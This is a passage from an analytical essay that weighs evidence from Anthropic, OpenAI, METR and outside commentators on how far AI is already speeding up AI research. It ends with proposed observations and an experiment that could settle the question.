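There is also direct evidence from outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A small error in the ratings couldn't explain such a large increase, but the figure doesn't measure how good or important the work was.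 It would be more convincing if outside researchers rated the same work.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the article also describes the test as measuring whether Claude could pick a better step than the person, which is a different measure, so it's hard to judge how good 64% is.

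OpenAI distinguishes more clearly between what agents and people do. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

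OpenAI's November follow-up describes uneven performance by the agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. This doesn't fit neatly with the argument about easy checking, because code is usually among the easier things to test.

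In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that in September the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam puts the equivalent figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes for Google's. The gap is smaller when he compares the same models, but the benchmark estimate is still 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

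The twelve-minute figure is compatible with finishing nearly half of the tasks that last hours if agents complete many long tasks but also fail at some short ones. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which would make 80% reliability hard for any agent to reach. Even so, companies can't leave an agent to work alone if it regularly fails at short tasks and they have no easy way to notice.

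### Has AI already made AI research faster?

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

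Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index combining benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

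The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. So METR may have measured AI helping to build models that are better at things people can easily check. That would still matter a great deal, but it wouldn't show that AI can do every kind of research.

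Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has already met a threshold in its safety policy, which is progress at twice its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's central estimate supports Cotra, but it is uncertain and close enough to the threshold that the company could still be below it.

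Faster AI research wouldn't remove the delays in other fields. Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example: AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think drugs could be tested faster and want people to work out how. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doesn't expect any achievement in a lab to suddenly put everyone out of work.

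### What would settle the disagreement?

More famous theorems won't help much, because both sides already expect AI to keep proving them. These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If mathematical ability carries over | If cheap checking explains most of the success |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review papers by AI agents that had only a broad research goal, without knowing who wrote them | They accept a growing share, in several fields | They keep rejecting nearly all of them |
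| METR's staff judge new evaluations that models design | They start using some | They still find almost none useful |
| AI and specialists each choose laboratory experiments on the same budget | AI's choices lead to at least as many findings that others can repeat | AI does clearly worse, even in fields it knows well from the literature |
| Companies record how often agents finish ordinary research tasks | Reliability rises about as fast as benchmark scores | The gap keeps growing |

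A developer could also test the connection directly. It could take two copies of a model and give one of them a lot of extra practice on mathematics that can be checked automatically. Researchers in biology or economics would then compare the two copies' research plans, without knowing which copy wrote which, and carry out some of them. If the extra mathematics made the plans better, that would be much stronger evidence for the argument than another mathematical proof.

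Only the companies can run this experiment on the most capable models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how far AI will automate AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.
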